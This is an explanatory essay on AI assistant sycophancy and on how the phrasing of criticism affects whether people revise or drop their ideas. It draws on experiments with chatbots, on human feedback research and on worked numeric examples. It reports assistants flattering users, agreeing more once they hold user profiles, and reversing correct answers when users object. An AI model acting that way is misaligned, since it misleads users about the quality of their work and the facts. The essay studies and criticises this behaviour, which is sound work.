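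Assistants can also become more agreeable as they learn about a user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. According to Penn State, a two-week study of 38 people's everyday conversations with a chatbot also found that stored details about users can make the chatbot more likely to agree with them. A novelist who has discussed the same book with an assistant for months may therefore get a less critical reading than a new user would.

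### The chatbot people prefer

Hall and Hart (2026) tested how people respond to agreement in a study that Lee (2026) describes in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). Each of 438 people chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, another challenged them, and the third, a popular model, used its default behaviour.

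People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer answers and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

That last result suggests that people who don't ask for criticism won't get much. But it doesn't prove the two chatbots were equivalent. If the three groups were about the same size, the experiment would often have missed differences smaller than a third of a standard deviation.

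The benefits of being challenged are also uncertain. People may feel they have learned something when they haven't, and they may write more just because they are defending themselves. Hall and Hart studied a single conversation about a relationship and did not measure whether anyone made a better decision.

For someone with an idea, the finding about users wanting to return to an assistant may matter most. A student who dislikes an assistant's criticism can easily switch to one that praises her premise instead of abandoning her story.

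### Verdicts that change when users object

A user may be able to get a different judgment from the same assistant. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, describes asking an AI about a poem he had written. The AI praised the poem, then agreed with him when he replied that it was trash.

Researchers have mostly studied such reversals with factual claims. Illingworth cites a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers objected to correct answers about climate change from 15 models. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. In Illingworth's own 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, none of them gave way at the first objection, and Claude and Gemini never did. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations, four of them after he said he was a climate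 scientist.

The two tests' results may differ because they used different models, since the report names only two of its 15. Other results vary just as widely. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which seven models affirmed a repeated falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting it. Heterodox Academy's *Could Artificial Intelligence undermine constructive disagreement?* reports an earlier test with simulated users, in which 3% to 20% of replies gave some validation to implausible claims such as secret water-powered engines.

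Assistants probably reverse their judgments of ideas more easily than their answers to factual questions, because they have no fact to rely on. They may also adjust their first judgment to how the user seems to feel. Moresapien's *AI Sycophancy* describes a study in which a model's opinion of an argument depended on whether the user had hinted at liking or disliking it.

This makes an assistant's verdict a poor reason to drop an idea or to keep it. In the earlier example, the AI called 80% of bad ideas and 20% of good ones weak, so its criticism lowered the student's estimate from 0.30 to 0.10, below the 0.15 she needs to continue. Now suppose she said she wasn't sure about the story when she introduced it, and that the assistant just echoes a user's doubts half the time. When users sound doubtful, it would then call 90% of bad ideas and 60% of good ones weak. Its criticism should lower her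 estimate only to 0.22, so she should continue.

If she objects and the assistant starts praising the story, her estimate should stay at 0.22, because an assistant that backs down whenever anyone objects will do so whether the idea is good or bad.

A change of verdict is more informative when she has given the assistant a reason to change it. If she explains that the letters come from a keeper who hasn't arrived yet, and the assistant then calls the premise less predictable than it thought, it may be responding to the story rather than to her displeasure.

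### What developers want from assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI describes its document, the Model Spec, as a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). A February 2025 update, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*, called for ChatGPT to act as "a firm sounding board" for ideas instead of "a sponge that doles out praise". According to a Verge article reproduced by Techyes, ChatGPT should give constructive criticism when someone asks it to critique their work, and the same factual answer however they phrase the question.

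In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its model, Claude, to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the ...". Claude may express a judgement tactfully, but it should not flatter people or give deliberately vague answers to placate them. Anthropic also wants it to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. OpenAI released its overly flattering update to GPT-4o about two months after publishing the passage about the sponge. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests the company has since developed to measure how closely its models follow the Model Spec.

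These rules conflict when a beginner shows an assistant a weak idea. Suppose the lighthouse premise really is predictable. A tactful assistant might start with the atmosphere and the keeper's voice, and not mention the ending until its fourth paragraph. Even if every sentence were true, the student could conclude that the story needs only minor edits.

Whether praise is honest also depends on the standard used to judge the work. "This is a strong first attempt" may be accurate for a beginner's story, and Vennemeyer and colleagues' method would allow more praise for a beginner than for a professional who wrote the same story. But the comment could mislead the beginner if she is deciding whether to spend a year turning the story into a novel. The assistant needs to know about her and her plans to choose the right standard, but knowing such things also seems to make assistants more likely to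 agree with users when they shouldn't.

Respecting her decisions can be a reason for the assistant to speak up or to stay quiet. She can't make an informed choice if it hides its doubts, but saying "I would drop this" goes some way towards making the choice for her. These reasons conflict most if she asks only for help with the dialogue. A reasonable compromise seems to be mentioning the predictable ending once and then giving the help she asked for. It would also be more honest for the assistant to present its doubt as an opinion rather than a fact, since it can't be certain that readers will dislike a premise.

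### Too much praise or too little

The commentator Budd (2025) worries that assistants rarely call an idea weak, and that part of us believes them when they call one promising. If so, people keep pursuing bad ideas that a frank critic would have persuaded them to drop, and they lose weeks of work or their savings.

How much harm a flattering assistant does depends on what people would have done otherwise, as Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, a reply to the study in *Science*. A student loses little by consulting one if her friends already love everything she writes, but much more if it replaces a classmate who used to tell her the truth.

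The opposite worry is that less flattering assistants will lead people to abandon good ideas. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments in which people argued back less and were persuaded more when they thought they were talking to an AI. However, in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, Hedrih (2026) describes other experiments in which people thought disagreeable chatbots were highly biased.

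Developers could quite quickly make assistants much more critical. Lee also describes a study by De La Rosa and Madisetti, who ran 1,280 conversations between eight models and simulated users with delusions. Instructing the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut the replies that affirmed delusions by 73.8%. The study involved no real users or creative ideas, but it suggests that changing a model's instructions can greatly reduce how often it agrees with users.

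A sudden increase in criticism could mislead people who are used to flattery. Suppose a student gives her idea a 0.60 chance of being good, and still believes that the assistant calls only 30% of bad ideas and 3% of good ones weak. If it criticises her idea, she lowers her estimate to 0.13 and stops. But if a new version calls 80% of bad ideas and 20% of good ones weak, she should lower her estimate only to 0.27 and continue. Developers could reduce this risk by telling users when they make an assistant more critical.

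Which worry is more serious depends largely on how well the assistant can tell good ideas from bad ones. In the worked example, a student who drops a good idea loses 17 units, because she gives up 20 units of value and saves 3 units of effort. Dropping a bad idea saves her 3 units. If there are 30 good ideas and 70 bad ones, obeying the assistant is better than finishing everything only if the assistant calls bad ideas weak at least 2.4 times as often as good ones. The AI that the students believed in called bad ideas weak four times as often as good ones, while the classmate did so only one and a half times as often. Tests of sycophancy can't establish this ratio for real assistants, because they count praise for weak work but not criticism of good work.

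## How the wording of criticism affects whether people revise or stop

An AI assistant can describe a real weakness in an idea in many ways, some of which may lead people to revise the idea and others to stop working on it. Researchers can test this by keeping the critic the same and varying only the message. The best-known experiments used human critics and changed a sentence or two.

### High standards and assurance

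In *The mentor's dilemma*, Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) gave Black and White undergraduates detailed, mostly negative comments on their essays from a White reviewer. Some students got only the criticism. Others also got general praise, or read that the reviewer had high standards and believed the student could meet them. When students got only criticism, Black students were more likely than White students to think the reviewer was biased, and they reported the lowest motivation. Adding praise helped only a little. Adding the message about high standards and the student's ability to meet them removed the differences in perceived bias and motivation. In a second experiment, Black students were still less motivated when the reviewer mentioned high standards without assuring students they could meet them.

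Those students only said how motivated they felt, but Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014), in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, counted how many students revised their work. In their first experiment, 44 American seventh-graders, aged 12 or 13, wrote essays about a personal hero, and their White teachers commented on the essays as usual. The researchers then attached a note in the teacher's handwriting. Some students' notes said the teacher had written the comments because "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach ...", while the others' notes said only that the comments were feedback. Students had about a week to hand in a revised essay, and the table shows how many did.

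| Students | With the high-standards note | With the neutral note |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 7 of 11 (64%) | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| White | 9 of 11 (82%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |

This is closer to abandonment than a stated intention is, although students who didn't revise had at least finished a first draft.

The difference among Black students amounts to four children. If the note had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear in the raw counts about 20% of the time. The gap was statistically significant only after Yeager and colleagues adjusted for gender, teacher and the quality of the first draft, which changed the estimates for Black students to 71% and 17%. The gap among White students could be due to chance. But the note's effect didn't differ significantly between the two groups, so we can't conclude that it helps only Black students.

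A year later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 44 new students who had to hand in a revision. The note no longer affected how many students handed one in, but those who received it made more than twice as many of the corrections their teachers had suggested. Wording can evidently affect how much criticism people act on even when they are required to revise.

Troy, Moua and Van Boekel (2024) tried a similar note with 94 undergraduates and did not replicate the earlier findings. University students may need it less, since the university already showed some faith in them by admitting them. But the true effect could also be much weaker than the original experiments suggest, because those experiments were so small.

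### Whether an AI can say this credibly

*Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback* (Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues, 2025) attributes the note's effect to students often not knowing why a teacher is criticising them. A teacher may see criticism as a sign of respect, while the student thinks, "My teacher thinks I'm dumb." The note tells the student that the criticism is a sign of respect.

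Users have less reason to wonder whether an AI assistant dislikes them than students have with a teacher, so a note assuring them that they can do better would have less worry to relieve. They also have more reason to doubt the assurance, because an assistant that has read a two-paragraph outline has almost no basis for it, while a teacher who has marked a student's work for months has some. Even with notes from teachers, Yeager and colleagues included only students with average grades of B or C, because they thought that failing students would find the message insincere and top students would find it odd.

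Users also know that an assistant may tell everyone the same thing. The notes in the experiment were just as generic, because teachers had written them in advance and the researchers handed them out at random, but the students didn't know that.

Lack of trust is another obstacle. FE News' *AI or Teacher Feedback* describes a survey of 6,960 students at four Australian universities. According to Open Forum's *How students use*, 84% of those who used AI feedback found it helpful and 82% said the same of their teachers' feedback, but they trusted the AI feedback much less. Researchers led by the University of Surrey argue that AI can't fully replicate the relationships that make feedback effective.

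The education company Amplify (2024) has proposed using high standards and assurance in AI feedback. As of 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which an AI gave a note expressing both under its own name and researchers counted how many people revised. Researchers could easily run one by attaching Yeager and colleagues' two notes to an AI's comments.

An AI's assurance will probably be more convincing if it refers to something in the work that the writer can check. For example, an assistant could tell a student writing a story about a lighthouse keeper that her first letter hints at the keeper's fear without naming it, and that the third letter could do the same. That is more specific than telling her it knows she can write a great ending.

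### Telling people what to fix

In *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both*, Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 329 students on a design and programming course to receive one of three kinds of AI feedback on study materials they were writing for one another, such as multiple-choice questions. All the feedback began with a summary and a list of strengths, followed by instructions (such as to make the wrong answers more plausible), questions (such as whether one answer stood out from the rest), or both.

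Students revised 12.1% of their materials after feedback with questions alone, 21.1% after instructions alone and 27.5% after both. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. The combined feedback was also the longest, averaging 134 words, compared with 83 for instructions alone, so students may have revised slightly more because it contained more suggestions.

Alsaiari and colleagues think that some students whose feedback contained only questions considered them carefully and decided to change nothing. That is possible, but students may also have found it easier to skip a question than an instruction. The task counted for only a small part of their grade, and students left most of their materials unchanged whichever kind of feedback they got.

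The wording made no significant difference to students' confidence or to the quality of the finished resources. Little difference in quality should be expected, because so few students revised. If each revision had raised a resource's score by half a point out of five, the extra revisions after combined feedback would have put that group's average less than a tenth of a point above the average of the group given only questions. The experiment couldn't reliably detect a difference that small.

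In *VizCrit*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how directly feedback should tell novices what to do. They asked 36 students with little or no design experience to improve a flawed poster for a dance workshop. One group of 12 could read textbook explanations of design principles such as alignment. Another saw markings on the poster that drew attention to these principles, for example by showing which text stood out most. The third saw markings that identified specific faults and proposed fixes. A program using fixed rules, not a chatbot, produced the markings.

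| Result | Textbook text | Markings that raise awareness | Markings with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design faults left | 1.92 | 1.54 | 0.75 |
| Self-rated creative experience, out of 100 | 65 | 72 | 83 |
| Creativity rated by experts, out of 10 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

People who saw repairs left fewer faults and felt more creative than people who had only the textbook. Experts didn't rate their posters as more creative. The textbook group's average was two points higher, a difference reported as not significant, but with only 12 people in each group, a real difference could easily go undetected. The experts were also members of the research team, so an independent panel would be more convincing.

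People acted immediately on 82% of the suggested repairs, compared with 42% of the markings that only raised awareness. One participant enlarged the title, saw that the program still flagged it, and prepared to enlarge it again without questioning the assessment. Another, whose markings suggested no repairs, decided "I'll be satisfied with that" when she saw that the program still rated her title's emphasis as only medium.

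Suggesting a fix therefore seems to make people more likely to change something, but may also make them less likely to look for their own solution. The researchers supplied the poster, so nobody in this experiment could abandon an idea of their own.

Explanations may also affect whether people take bad news seriously. Petrova (2026), in *Intellectual humility predicts how well you handle failing a test*, describes an experiment by Ryu and colleagues in which 196 adults tried five very hard puzzles. The researchers falsely told them that 67% of earlier participants had solved all five. Some people learned only which answers were wrong, and others also got hints about the underlying rules.

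Among people who got hints, those who more readily admitted that they might be wrong were also more willing to accept the test as valid. This link didn't appear among people who got no hints. Because the finding depends on a personality trait, it doesn't show that hints make people in general accept a harsh result. In a further experiment with 441 students, those with more of this trait were also more likely to choose feedback with hints over a quick verdict. Such users may get little from an assistant that calls their premise derivative without offering hints.

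Encouragement and questions may help with different things. *An AI chatbot's feedback style can alter your brain activity during learning* (Petrova, 2025) describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which a chatbot taught 93 students about the heart and blood vessels. After each of 15 lessons, the chatbot asked them to reflect on their understanding, encouraged them, or suggested a break.

Students who got encouragement from the chatbot, or a prompt to reflect, remembered more than those told to take a break. Those prompted to reflect were also best at applying what they had learned to new problems. Brain scans showed different patterns of activity in the three groups, but the test scores are more useful for deciding how to word feedback. The chatbot never criticised anyone's ideas, so the experiment can't show whether "Don't be discouraged" would keep someone from abandoning a story.

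### Saying how sure the critic is

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their own decisions when an AI expressed high certainty than when it expressed low certainty, by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. Adding explanations made no difference to their confidence.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some people saw no information about the AI's uncertainty. Others saw one number for the whole answer, a number for each step of the reasoning, or coloured highlighting on each uncertain word.

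Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more. The other two formats did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw a figure for each step of the reasoning also checked less themselves, perhaps because the figures seemed to make checking unnecessary. None of the formats reliably made people more accurate, so more detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful.

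The way an AI phrases its doubt can also affect how much people rely on it. Villavicencio and colleagues summarise an earlier finding by Sunnie Kim and colleagues that "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on an AI's wrong answers, while an impersonal phrase about uncertainty had less effect. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept an AI's answers, but no more accurate. That could happen if an AI hedges about its right answers as often as its wrong ones.

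In the earlier example of 100 story ideas, the AI rated 6 good ideas and 56 bad ones as weak, and students who followed its ratings dropped all 62. Suppose it instead rated 4 of those good ideas and 6 of the bad ones as uncertain. An idea rated uncertain would have a 40% chance of being good, well above the 15% at which continuing is worthwhile. If students continued with those ten ideas, they would gain 17 units for each good one and lose 3 for each bad one, a total gain of 50.

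If the AI instead hedges half of its criticisms at random, it will hedge its criticisms of 3 good ideas and 28 bad ones. Students who continue with all 31 ideas lose 33 units overall. Stated uncertainty helps only if the AI is unsure more often when its criticism is wrong than when it is right.

All these experiments used questions with right answers. Nobody seems to have tested whether people are less likely to drop their own ideas when an AI says its criticism might be wrong.

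### How to phrase criticism

Critics should judge the work, not the person. The evidence for this comes mainly from studies of human critics, including Kluger and DeNisi's finding that feedback works less well when it draws attention to the self. Teaching guidance from MIT cites related research in which children often praised for their intelligence were more likely to see ability as fixed than children praised for their strategies and effort. The experiments with invented symbols suggest that just changing a pronoun is not enough.

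Tests of automated feedback best support criticism that names the specific fault and suggests a repair. Students revised more after instructions from an AI than after questions alone, and novices left fewer faults when a program proposed repairs. Research on human critics also found that newcomers were more likely to return when their rejections were explained. But because people readily follow proposed repairs, an assistant should describe the fault clearly enough for the author to find a different one. For example, it could say that the third letter in a story reveals the ending too early, then suggest moving the letter as one option.

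An assistant should also distinguish flaws the author can fix from flaws that are fatal to the idea. This is an inference, since no experiment described here varied whether the criticism made that distinction. An author who reads a list of eight faults may assume that they are all equally serious, or that having eight faults makes the idea hopeless. An assistant could say, "You can fix all of these except the third without giving up the premise." To decide whether a flaw is fatal, it can ask whether the author would still want the idea after fixing it. If removing the misdirected letters would solve the problem but leave nothing she cares about, the flaw is fatal even though the repair is easy.

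Researchers have partly tested having AI systems state their confidence and the basis for it, but only for factual answers and predictions, and the results are mixed. When nobody can check how often an assistant is right about stories, the basis may matter more than a numerical confidence level. "I have seen many stories about misdirected letters, but I can't tell how readers will respond to yours" separates a claim about the genre from a guess about an audience, so the author can give more weight to the claim and ask real readers about the guess.

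Critics should avoid giving scores or rankings without reasons. Most of the evidence for this comes from research on feedback in general, which found that feedback with more information had larger benefits. The teachers in Yeager and colleagues' first experiment also didn't show students their grades, because earlier research suggested that students who see a grade may disregard the comments.

In *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary*, Yang, Uhde and colleagues (2025) asked 137 people to write a cover letter for a job. They later gave them harsh comments generated by GPT-4, along with a randomly assigned score of 2 or 4 out of 5. People with the low score changed their letters more, but this didn't make the letters better. However, everyone had to revise, and the score came with detailed comments. A low score might make people work harder when they have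 to continue but give up when they are free to stop.

An assistant should ask about the author's aim before judging an idea, because a predictable ending may spoil a mystery but suit a story for young children. This recommendation is also inferred, though what people say about feedback supports it. Some of the cover-letter writers said they had decided what to change according to their own goals, and one cared about "still being true to myself". Asking takes one sentence and may prevent the assistant from recommending a safer idea that the author doesn't want to write.

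The advice to leave the decision to the user is also an inference. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026) describes a system in which students choose which of an AI's suggestions to address, then discuss those suggestions with the AI. This gives them control over revisions, but choosing between suggestions is different from deciding whether an idea deserves more work. An assistant can leave that decision open by explaining what continuing would require and what would have to go right. Ending with "It's up to you" adds little if the assistant has spent the rest of its response telling the user to stop.

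### Whether gentle wording hides the truth

Some of this advice makes criticism easier to accept, so people may not notice how serious it is. Yang and colleagues tested this in the same cover-letter experiment. Half the participants saw an extra paragraph after the harsh comments that presented them in a positive light. One applicant, for example, read that her letter showed "a fundamental misunderstanding of the job's nature" and then that it was "a promising foundation".

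The extra paragraph made people rate the feedback as fairer, at 6.17 out of 7 on average compared with 5.45 without it. It also made them feel more capable while revising, but had no significant effect on how much they changed their letters or on how good independent raters thought the revised letters were. Gentle wording therefore doesn't seem to have stopped people from acting on the criticism, at least when none of the criticism was removed.

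But people who saw the positive paragraph also rated the effort and quality of their own revisions higher than those who didn't (5.62 against 5.15), although the raters found no difference. This is slight evidence that softening criticism can mislead people. The positive paragraph may not have protected their confidence much either, because people's belief in their ability to write such letters tended to fall after the criticism whether or not they had seen that paragraph.

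The safest rule is to phrase criticism politely while still stating the problem clearly. "This ending is easy to guess, and a guessable ending will probably put off mystery readers" is polite and leaves no doubt about the problem. "You might possibly consider looking at the ending" is equally polite, but the author could reasonably ignore it. Yeager and colleagues also warn that excessive praise can suggest low expectations, so padding criticism with it is a poor way to encourage someone, as well as dishonest.

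Sometimes an assistant should advise a user to drop an idea. An inventor designing a perpetual-motion machine needs to know that it can't work, and a researcher needs to know if a proposed experiment has already been published, to avoid repeating it by accident. An assistant should give this advice plainly when it has strong evidence of a flaw that defeats the user's own aim, and when any repair would take more effort than the idea is likely to be worth. It should do the same when continuing could seriously harm someone else. Expressing doubt it doesn't have would mislead the user.

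Criticism can still identify exactly what to drop. The inventor may have built an unusually good bearing, and the researcher may be able to test the published result on a new group of people. The case for dropping an idea is weaker when the verdict is a matter of taste and the next step takes little effort. If the student can write one more scene in an evening, she will probably learn more about her premise from writing it than from another opinion.

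### A plan for a tutoring app

Suppose a university student with no business experience plans an app that gives 14-year-olds maths practice and sends their parents a weekly report, for £15 a month. Four parents, all family friends, have told him they would probably subscribe. He is about to pay a developer £4,000, and he asks an AI assistant what it thinks of the plan.

Suppose a man asks an AI assistant about his plan for a tutoring app, and it replies, "This is a weak idea in a crowded market. 3/10." He learns that something is wrong but not what. He may conclude that no tutoring app could succeed, or that he is bad at business, although the reply gives him no evidence for either. He will probably drop the plan if he trusts the assistant. Otherwise, he will probably go ahead without changing the plan, because the reply contains nothing he could use to improve it.

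Padded praise would mislead him in the other direction: "What a thoughtful idea! Personalised learning is growing fast, and your passion really shows. You may want to think about pricing at some point, but this is a fantastic start." He would probably believe that the plan is sound and that the price is a detail he can settle after building the app. The reply mentions the plan's main weakness but makes it sound unimportant. If he already thinks assistants flatter everyone, he will learn almost nothing from it.

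The AI might give a more useful reply by first asking whether he wants a business or mainly a project to learn from. If he says a business, it could continue: "The main risk is that parents won't pay £15 a month. The four you asked are friends, and free practice apps already exist. I'm confident about the competition, but I don't know what parents near you would pay. Before hiring a developer, you could offer ten families a month of worksheets and reports at that price. If almost nobody pays, I would drop the subscription, though you might still be able to sell the reports to schools."

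He would now believe that the plan depends on one doubtful assumption, that the assistant doesn't know whether it is true, and that he can easily find out. He would also know from the reply what result should make him stop. He could still abandon the plan, but for a better reason than a stranger's low score.

Some invented numbers show what the difference could be worth. Suppose there is a 30% chance that enough parents will pay for the app to earn £10,000 before the developer's fee, and that otherwise it earns nothing. Building it immediately loses him £1,000 on average, and dropping it leaves him no better or worse off. If a £200 trial gives the right answer 80% of the time, and he builds the app only when the trial succeeds, he gains £680 on average.

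On average, he would lose money if he acted on the praise, a loss he would avoid by obeying the bare verdict. The specific criticism leaves him better off than either, but only because it identifies the right problem. If parents would pay but their children would stop using the app after a week, a trial that only counts payments could succeed and lead him to waste £4,000. Because an AI's answers are more persuasive when it gives reasons, he might also be slower to notice that it had overlooked the children. He could ask the assistant what else would make the plan fail, and ask a few 14-year-olds whether they would use the app.
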